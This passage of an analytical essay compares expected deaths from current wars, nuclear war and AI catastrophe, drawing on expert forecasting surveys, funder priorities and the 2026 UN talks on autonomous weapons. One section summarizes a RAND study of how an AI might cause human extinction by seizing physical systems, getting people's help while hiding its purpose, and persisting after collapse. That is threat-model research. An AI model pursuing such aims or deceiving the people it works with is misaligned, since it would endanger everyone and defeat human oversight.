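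Combining the two scenarios into one forecast requires a probability for each. If rapid progress has a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, ignoring anything in between, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5%, or 2.2%. These weights are invented. The panel made its most public mistake in obtaining real ones.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an error in an early report from the panel. The institute had asked what percentage of panel members would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 30% of the panel to call it something else, should answer 70%, even though they give slow progress a probability of 100%. The institute accepted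 the point and revised both the report and its introduction to the panel. The mistake affected the probabilities assigned to the scenarios, so it gives no reason to reject the later forecasts made within each one.

The same critic objected that even the slowest scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. The institute's summary of the ninth wave describes much less capable AI in that scenario. Still, someone who expects AI to stall before it becomes a capable assistant should treat the slow-progress figures as too high.

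A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 339 experts, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence, so the panel is not simply repeating the industry's warnings.

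The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters therefore expect serious accidents and attacks but doubt that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and deliberate weaponization by humans. The death threshold is low by the standards of war, and another strike like the one on the school in Minab would meet it if investigators established that AI was the cause.

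None of these answers is a forecast of war. The panel's earlier wave on security and geopolitics is the more natural place to look for its views on conflict between states.

### The MIT Delphi study

The most quoted recent number is much higher than any of these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They gave the category covering weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of reaching the highest level, "catastrophic", if governments and companies carried on as usual, and a 12% chance if they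 took practical, affordable precautions.

The 21% covers much more than mass death, although journalists have read it as a forecast of that. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five risk that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that might kill millions. Further down, the article gives the study's definition, which counts more than a million deaths as catastrophic, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses with no deaths. The scale also covers eight other kinds of harm, including the collapse of infrastructure across a continent and a state with total surveillance.

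At least one expert seems to have given a high probability because of financial losses alone. The study reproduces a comment that cyberattacks using AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. On that reading of the scale, a catastrophe is almost certain even if AI never kills anyone. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because existing damage exceeded that amount.

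The panel's cybercrime forecasts show how close the new threshold is. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert on the panel expected $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. Filling in the missing years gives about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. AI would not cause all of these losses, and many would come from fraud, which the Delphi study rated separately. Still, ordinary crime could cause losses close to $100 billion over five years, whereas a million deaths would exceed the direct toll of any current war.

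The results for the other risks support the same conclusion. Experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, and they put none of the 24 risks below 5%, even with precautions in place. Those risks include toxic content and the devaluation of creative work, and few experts can have meant that toxic content has at least a 5% chance of killing a million people by 2030.

Most readers want the chance of a catastrophe involving a million deaths. That is the 21% multiplied by the proportion of those catastrophes that would involve a million deaths, but the study did not collect estimates of that proportion. If it were one in ten, the chance would be about 2%, and if it were half, about 10%.

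The 21% is also a mean, so a few very high answers can raise it a lot. If four experts say 5% and a fifth says 85%, the mean is 21% and the median is 5%. The study's 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% describes how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of people like its participants, not where the true risk lies.

Another mistake is to combine the probabilities for different categories. In the forecasts, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance that one or more would do so would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But they are not independent, because an AI-designed cyberattack could count as a dangerous capability, a weapon and a security failure at once. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation and did not ask the experts for a combined probability.

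The researchers acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk with no measured record as forecasters, and that in earlier research such specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. Some participants had nominated themselves, and only about a fifth of the invitees the researchers could track took part. Each person rated only the risks they claimed to understand, and 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. People who choose to study a danger may be more worried about it than colleagues who don't. The researchers chose specialists because, they argue, generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a good argument for trusting the panel's ranking of the risks more than its probabilities.

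They also argue that the results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. But the platform question they cite concerned 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, so the agreement doesn't support reading the 21% as a chance of a million deaths.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides a closer comparison. Its experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. This is lower than the Delphi study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though it covers every kind of AI harm and uses the same financial threshold and a far lower death threshold. Some of the gap may come from harms that only the Delphi study counts, such as the loss of democracy or privacy. The rest probably comes from the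 Delphi study using a mean and asking more worried people.

The most important criticism came from a reader, Vasco Grilo, after Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on an online forum. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, and might only have become associated with them because people now use it for nearly everything. This is the difference between deaths with AI present and deaths attributable to AI. His question can't be answered from the study, because its experts did not estimate the same harms without AI. The researchers list limitations of the panel and the scale, but they don't mention this one.

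### Checks for comparing forecasts

The Delphi study's 21% and the 5% that nuclear experts gave in 2024 for a nuclear catastrophe have little in common, so they don't show that AI is four times as dangerous as nuclear war. The table compares the two figures and includes the forecasts from 2022 and 2026.

| Survey | Median or mean forecast | What would count | Deadline | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
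| 2022 tournament | Nuclear weapons 1.83%, AI 0.73% | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | Superforecasters |
| 2024 nuclear study | Nuclear weapons 5% | At least 10 million deaths | 2045 | Nuclear experts |
| MIT Delphi study, 2025 | Weapons and cyberattacks using AI 21% | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Specialists in AI risk |
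| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026 | AI 1% (slow progress) or 5% (rapid) | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | AI experts |

**Do the forecasts use the same threshold?** Forecasters will nearly always give a higher probability to a million deaths than to 800 million, whatever the cause. Saeri and colleagues give this as a reason why their probabilities are far above the 2022 tournament's range of 0.01% to 0.35% for AI by 2030. Definitions that join conditions with "or" need particular care, because the probability depends largely on the condition that is easiest to meet.

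The two forecasts cover different periods. If each risk is spread evenly over its period, the Delphi study's 21% over five years is 4.6% a year and the nuclear experts' 5% over 20 years is 0.26% a year. Correcting only for the period widens the gap from four times to 18 times. But the forecasts also use different thresholds. If fewer than one in 18 of the catastrophes the Delphi experts had in mind would kill 10 million people, a nuclear catastrophe is more likely in any given year than an AI catastrophe that deadly. A proportion that low seems quite possible, because the Delphi category includes costly cyberattacks.

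Which risk looks greater can depend on whose forecasts are used. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were 2.5 times as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2050. Replacing only their AI forecast with the AI experts' 5% makes AI 2.7 times as likely as nuclear weapons. Small groups can differ by far more than this, as they did when the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. It is best to compare forecasts of both risks by the same people. If there are none, specialists should at least be compared with specialists, whose forecasts for 2050 were 5% for AI and 3.4% for nuclear weapons.

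Many surveys leave forecasters to decide whether a nuclear war that AI helped to cause counts as an AI catastrophe. The institute's summary of the ninth wave refers in one place to a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and elsewhere to an "AI-related" one. A war that began with a false alarm from an AI system might fit only the looser wording. The Delphi study's category includes nuclear weapons developed with AI's help, but it covers deliberate use, so a war that began with a false alarm would probably belong in another category.

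Whether nuclear wars attributable to AI are counted as nuclear risk or AI risk can decide which risk ranks higher. The superforecasters' figures for 2050 were 1.83% for nuclear weapons and 0.73% for AI. If AI multiplies the chance of nuclear war by 1.25, a fifth of the nuclear risk is attributable to AI. Moving that fifth to the AI side gives 1.46% for nuclear weapons and 1.10% for AI. If the multiplier is 1.5, a third of the nuclear risk moves, and AI ranks higher, at 1.34% to 1.22%. This assumes that the forecasters left such wars out of their AI figure. If some included them, moving them would count them twice.

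The AI forecasts in the tournament and the panel also cover disasters unrelated to warfare, such as an AI system escaping human control or a terrorist using a model to design a virus. AI-enabled warfare makes up only part of each figure, and none of these surveys gives a separate figure for it. In the panel's rapid scenario, AI accounts for 10 percentage points of risk by 2100 and all other causes for about 5, so AI-enabled warfare would have to make up about half of the AI risk to equal the other causes combined.

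The fairest comparison for the next few years uses specialists' forecasts for both risks and the higher threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity. The nuclear experts' forecast of 3.4% by 2050 is about 0.12% a year. The AI experts' forecasts for 2030 come to about 0.02% a year with slow progress and 0.22% with rapid progress. On these forecasts, nuclear war is about seven times as likely as an AI catastrophe if progress is slow, and a little over half as likely if it is rapid. Even with rapid progress, AI-enabled warfare would overtake nuclear war only if it made up more than about 55% of the AI risk. The panel ranked military systems behind infrastructure errors and cyberattacks as a cause of much smaller disasters, which suggests a lower share. However, a global catastrophe could have different causes.

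## Deciding which risk to put first

A funder with $10 million can remove only a small fraction of the risk from war or from AI catastrophe, and the size of that fraction can matter more than which risk is larger. Suppose risk A causes ten times as many expected deaths as risk B, but $10 million would remove either 0.001% of A or 0.1% of B. Spending the money on B would prevent ten times as many expected deaths.

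### What makes a risk a priority

The usual method compares problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the harm a problem causes, often measured in expected deaths. Tractability is the proportion of that harm that more effort would remove. Neglectedness is how little effort others are making, which matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest gains. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd recommends looking for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve most there. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, whose estimates of great-power war appear above.

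Funders can easily count neglectedness twice. An estimate of what the next $10 million would achieve already reflects what everyone else is doing, so a funder who has such an estimate should not give a risk extra weight for being neglected.

A fourth criterion is urgency, meaning whether acting later would still work. A peace programme that starts a year late can't save the people killed in that year's wars, but it can still prevent later deaths. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, a safeguard that arrives five years late loses a quarter of its value over 20 years. AI could be different, because a safeguard designed after a dangerous system is in use may be worthless. 80,000 Hours therefore argues that "we can't just wait to see how things go". One argument for still holding some money back is that by 2030 everyone will know whether AI progress was slow or rapid.

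Someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths soon, and to be confident of doing so, might fund work on neither risk. According to 80,000 Hours, about 10 million people in poorer countries die each year of illnesses that are cheap to prevent or manage. That is about 41 times the number that organized violence killed in 2025. The 80,000 Hours career guide chapter *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* argues that the fight against infectious disease saved more lives than world peace would have.

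### Expected deaths per year

The table puts the main estimates on one scale, using the 2025 death toll, the nuclear experts' 2024 forecast, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of AI experts.

| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Period | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current wars | Certain, if the 2025 rate continues | 244,600 a year | Each year | about 245,000 |
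| Nuclear catastrophe | 5% by 2045 | 100 million (assumed average) | 20 years | 250,000 |
| The part of the nuclear risk due to AI, if m = 1.2 | One sixth of the row above | Same | Same | about 42,000 |
| AI-related global catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% by 2030 | 830 million (10% of humanity, the minimum) | 4.5 years | about 150,000 |
| AI-related global catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% by 2030 | 830 million (the minimum) | 4.5 years | about 1.8 million |

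The last two rows cover every way AI could cause a catastrophe, so they aren't forecasts of AI-enabled warfare alone. Adding up the last column would be meaningless, because those two rows are alternatives (progress can't be both slow and rapid) and the 42,000 is already included in the 250,000.

Current wars and nuclear catastrophe nearly tie because the nuclear estimate assumes a toll of 100 million. If the average were 50 million, the nuclear figure would be half as large. The AI rows assume a much higher toll, which raises AI's expected deaths relative to those from nuclear war. A fairer comparison would use the forecast from a small 2022 panel of nuclear experts, which came to about a 0.12% chance per year of nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity. Multiplying that chance by 830 million, a tenth of the world's population, gives about 1 million expected deaths a year.

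### Which assumptions reverse the order

The speed of AI progress matters most. Someone who assigns probability q to rapid progress and 1 − q to slow progress should expect 150,000 + q × (1.8 million − 150,000) deaths a year from AI before 2030. That exceeds the toll of current wars if q is above about 6%, and the fairer nuclear figure of 1 million if q is above about half.

The ranking also depends on the period. If AI progress is slow, the experts' forecast rises from 0.08% by 2030 to 1% by 2050. Spread over those 20 years, the additional 0.92 percentage points come to about 380,000 expected deaths a year. So even with slow progress, AI accounts for more expected deaths a year than war after 2030, provided that wars stay at their 2025 level.

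Comparing human-directed war with AI-enabled warfare also requires an estimate of how much of the AI risk is military. Human-directed war, meaning current wars plus the nuclear risk that would exist without AI, accounts for about 453,000 expected deaths a year. AI-enabled warfare accounts for the 42,000 from AI's effect on nuclear war plus the military part of the last two rows. With slow progress, that total stays below 200,000 even if every AI catastrophe is military. With rapid progress, it exceeds the total for human-directed war if the military share is above about 22%, or above about half if nuclear war has the higher toll. These thresholds are rough because some forecasters may have included nuclear wars caused by AI in their AI figure, and the figure for current wars includes some deaths that AI has added.

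### How far to trust a tiny probability

The estimate for slow progress depends on a probability of 8 in 10,000. If the median expert had said 13 in 10,000, the estimate would match the one for current wars. Probably no one can tell those two probabilities apart. Checking a forecaster's record at this level would be hopeless, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have to make 1,250 such forecasts to expect one of the events to happen.

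Multiplying and dividing each small probability by ten turns 150,000 into a range from 15,000 to 1.5 million, and 1.8 million into a range from 180,000 to 18 million. Both ranges include the death toll of current wars, so a tenfold error could reverse either order. An error that large is quite possible, since in 2022 AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of 35 on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

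Picking the largest number in such a table also favours overestimates. If analysts estimate 20 rare risks and several estimates are far too high, the top-ranked risk is probably one of those. A funder can allow for this by moving the least certain estimates towards a more typical value before comparing the risks.

Some people refuse to act on probabilities that nobody can check. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, doubted that forecasts of human extinction from AI were much use for policy, and his team studied what was physically possible instead. But ignoring every small probability would also rule out most work on nuclear war, which experts gave a chance of about 0.25% a year. A better rule is to ask for evidence beyond the probability itself. Nuclear arsenals exist, false alarms have happened, and planners know roughly what the weapons would do. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe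 depends more on systems that don't exist yet.

### How organizations choose

Humanitarian organizations start with people whom wars are already harming, partly because a wounded person has a claim on help that a possible victim in 2045 may not have, and partly because aid workers can see whether food or medicine arrived. They are also concerned about AI. In *ICRC president* (2026), a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, Mirjana Spoljaric of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for human control over every weapon, technology and method of war. Such a rule protects people in current wars and might prevent worse ones.

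Founders Pledge agrees that autonomous weapons matter but thinks humanitarian groups concentrate on the wrong part of the problem. It calls these weapons a "threat multiplier" because they could raise the chance of a great-power war, a nuclear war or a disaster with advanced AI. It considers them neglected because the largest organizations work on humanitarian harm, the few people who study strategic dangers have little money, and the most popular remedy, a treaty banning the weapons, is not the most achievable.

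It therefore advises donors to fund research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures. These measures make rivals' behaviour easier to predict, and Founders Pledge says they have a record of regulating weapons that armies find useful. It would start with the states most likely to build autonomous weapons, perhaps in talks between two of them. The multiplier argument is sound, but its value depends on m. AI accounts for 42,000 expected nuclear deaths a year at m = 1.2, but only about 5,000 at m = 1.02.

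80,000 Hours ranks AI much higher than war. Its list of the most pressing world problems, which Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced in January, puts power-seeking AI systems first, the concentration of power among very few people second, and engineered pandemics third. A group of emerging challenges is fourth, and great-power conflict is fifth, ahead of farmed and wild animal suffering, global health and climate change.

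In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours explains that it merged its entries for nuclear weapons and great-power conflict because nuclear weapons are a major part of the most worrying wars.

The list ranks problems by how much an additional person could achieve, so fifth place doesn't mean war is the fifth-largest danger. It also gives great weight to future generations, which favours risks that could end humanity or permanently shape its future. 80,000 Hours estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war will directly cause such a catastrophe in the next century. A nuclear war that killed 500 million people but left most countries able to recover would therefore count for much less in this ranking than in a comparison of deaths.

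80,000 Hours is unusually clear about which beliefs produce its ranking. Someone who cares only about people alive today, but expects AI to match human abilities by 2030 and transform the world, would plausibly still put AI and engineered pandemics first. Someone who also rejects that forecast, 80,000 Hours' focus on catastrophes and its willingness to bet on uncertain projects might put global health first, so war does not come first in either case.

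One reason to give the list less weight on this question is that 80,000 Hours no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to the arrival of highly capable AI. It decided in April 2025 to concentrate on helping people manage that arrival, and it has said that its views on other problems will probably become outdated. It is also "pretty sure" that the list's order is wrong in at least some ways.

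Vermeer finds nuclear war and pandemics more tangible than an AI that exterminates humanity. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat in any scenario. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI could kill everyone. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

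They concluded that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, enough to rebuild the population. But a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, and a few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. In each case the AI would have to aim for extinction, take control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after society collapsed. They thought this would be immensely hard but couldn't rule it out.

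These results concern extinction, a much stricter test than mass casualties. An AI that lacked the last capability, or a nuclear war that left survivors, could still kill a billion people. Vermeer's advice therefore doesn't depend on ranking the two risks. He recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the worst greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research, because each would also reduce lesser harms.

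### Where the money and people are

Singer, who argues that humans are more likely than AI to start a nuclear war, thinks film plots influence which research gets funded. He traces the link between AI and nuclear weapons in popular culture to the 1957 film *The Invisible Boy*, and says scores of academic and think-tank projects now study whether AI would choose nuclear war. Their funders include the US Departments of Energy and Defense, Anthropic, the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Future of Life Institute.

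He puts these grants at "millions of dollars" in total and funding for research on existential risks from AI at "multiple billions", but gives no period or breakdown. Even if both sums are right, they don't show that research on dramatic scenarios has taken money from better projects. Some of that research is also useful for his own concerns. We can learn something about the advice a model might give from a simulation in which it escalates under a deadline, even if no government would let it launch a missile. His complaint is strongest against projects that study only machines with launch authority.

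Other figures make the field look small. 80,000 Hours says fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing risks from AI. It says about 1,000 work on alignment and control, which means making AI systems pursue the intended goals and containing those that don't. These figures may be compatible with Singer's. If 10,000 people each cost $200,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be $2 billion a year.

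Thousands of people in governments, think tanks and universities already work on preventing war, and 80,000 Hours considers the problem much less neglected than some of its other top problems. The organization makes an exception for people who understand both international conflict and advanced AI. Work on engineered pandemics receives $1 billion to $2 billion a year, about a five-hundredth of what is spent on climate change.

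Current, comparable spending figures for AI risk, nuclear risk and peacebuilding are hard to find. Headcounts are a poor substitute because 1,000 diplomats and 1,000 software engineers do not make equal progress for equal money. A donor can learn more by asking organizations what they would do with another $1 million and who else might fund that work.

### Measures that serve one risk or both

Some measures help whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, so a funder can support them without first settling the forecasts.

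| Measure | Effect on human-directed war | Effect on AI-enabled warfare | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian-harm rules for strikes | Limits strikes on targets that people find | Limits strikes on targets that software proposes | Governments can loosen the rules quickly |
| Crisis hotlines | Helps leaders correct misunderstandings | Helps them check an alarm from an AI system | Rivals must take part and answer |
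| Human control of nuclear launch | Almost none | Prevents a machine from launching | Outsiders can hardly verify it |
| Limits on fast delivery systems | Gives leaders more time | Covers weapons that rely on AI guidance | States that own the weapons must agree |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Almost none | Bans or restricts some weapons | Major military powers object |

Civilian-harm rules have the clearest benefits, but on a smaller scale. If the 2025 US campaign in Yemen had killed civilians at the previous campaign's rate per strike, it would have killed at most about 217 fewer people. The rules could have saved many more lives in Gaza, where the toll was far higher. They would do little to prevent a nuclear war, but their benefits don't depend on any forecast of AI progress.

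The survey by Williams and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the cost-effectiveness of hotlines, which are direct lines between governments. The experts surveyed thought a secure crisis network would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and that a $500 million campaign would raise the network's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points. The campaign would therefore cut the risk by 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5%. With 250,000 expected deaths a year, that would prevent 6,250 deaths a year, or 125,000 over 20 years, at about $4,000 per life saved.

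The superforecasters were less hopeful. They estimated a 15% cut in risk and a 1% chance of catastrophe, so with the same odds of adoption, the campaign would save an expected 15,000 lives at about $33,000 each. Both calculations assume that the network starts working at once and that a catastrophe would kill 100 million people on average, but they still show how a large risk can justify a campaign that will probably fail.

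Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches address only the risk from AI. Singer regards measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as purely symbolic, which seems a little harsh. If machines with launch authority accounted for even a tenth of AI's 42,000 expected deaths a year, governments that kept the promise would save 4,200 lives a year, and it would require little of them. Leaders are unlikely to delegate a first strike, so the promise matters most for automated retaliation. A failsafe review would also look for human mistakes and faults in older equipment.

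Singer would rather limit the hypersonic delivery systems that leave leaders less time to decide, such as Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and the US Dark Eagle. Inspectors can count these weapons more easily than they can inspect software, and a limit would give leaders more time however the guidance worked. But all three governments would have to give up weapons they have already paid for. Submarines can also fire ballistic missiles from close to a coast, so a limit on glide weapons alone would not guarantee a longer warning. Singer also recommends better defences and teaching political and military leaders what AI can and can't do, and the teaching needs no agreement with a rival.

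### The 2026 UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main attempt to regulate autonomous weapons is taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that at the convention's previous review conference, in December 2021, members could not agree to open negotiations. They settled for ten days of talks in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures. Human Rights Watch listed 40 countries that wanted new international law.

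Support had grown by the time members met again in Geneva in November 2026. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* reports that around 100 countries favoured legally binding rules. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution at the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations at once.

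Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) traces how the wording weakened over the week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., after Russia objected, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

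Governments therefore have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. A campaigner quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The new mandate goes further than the 2021 mandate because it calls for an instrument rather than just possible measures, but Russia and the United States can still veto the result.

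Accounts differ on how to divide the blame. Løvold, of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, holds both Russia and the United States responsible. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, says diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith but thought the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept. It also reports that China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one, while Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Russia was therefore the immediate obstacle, but persuading it alone would not have produced a strong treaty.

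Supporters could now negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. That would avoid the veto, but Russia, the United States and Israel could stay out. Founders Pledge had this problem in mind when it recommended working with the main military powers first. The US delegation said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons in meetings that same week, so talks between the two governments may be another way forward.

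A treaty's scope would matter as much as who signed it. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Banning those that target people would address the type most useful for a massacre. It would probably leave out decision-support systems such as Maven, because a human approves their targets, and those systems may already have added tens of thousands of deaths. Enforcement would be hard in places like El Fasher, where the RSF seems to have received weapons from abroad despite an arms embargo, so a treaty would have to restrain suppliers as well as armies.
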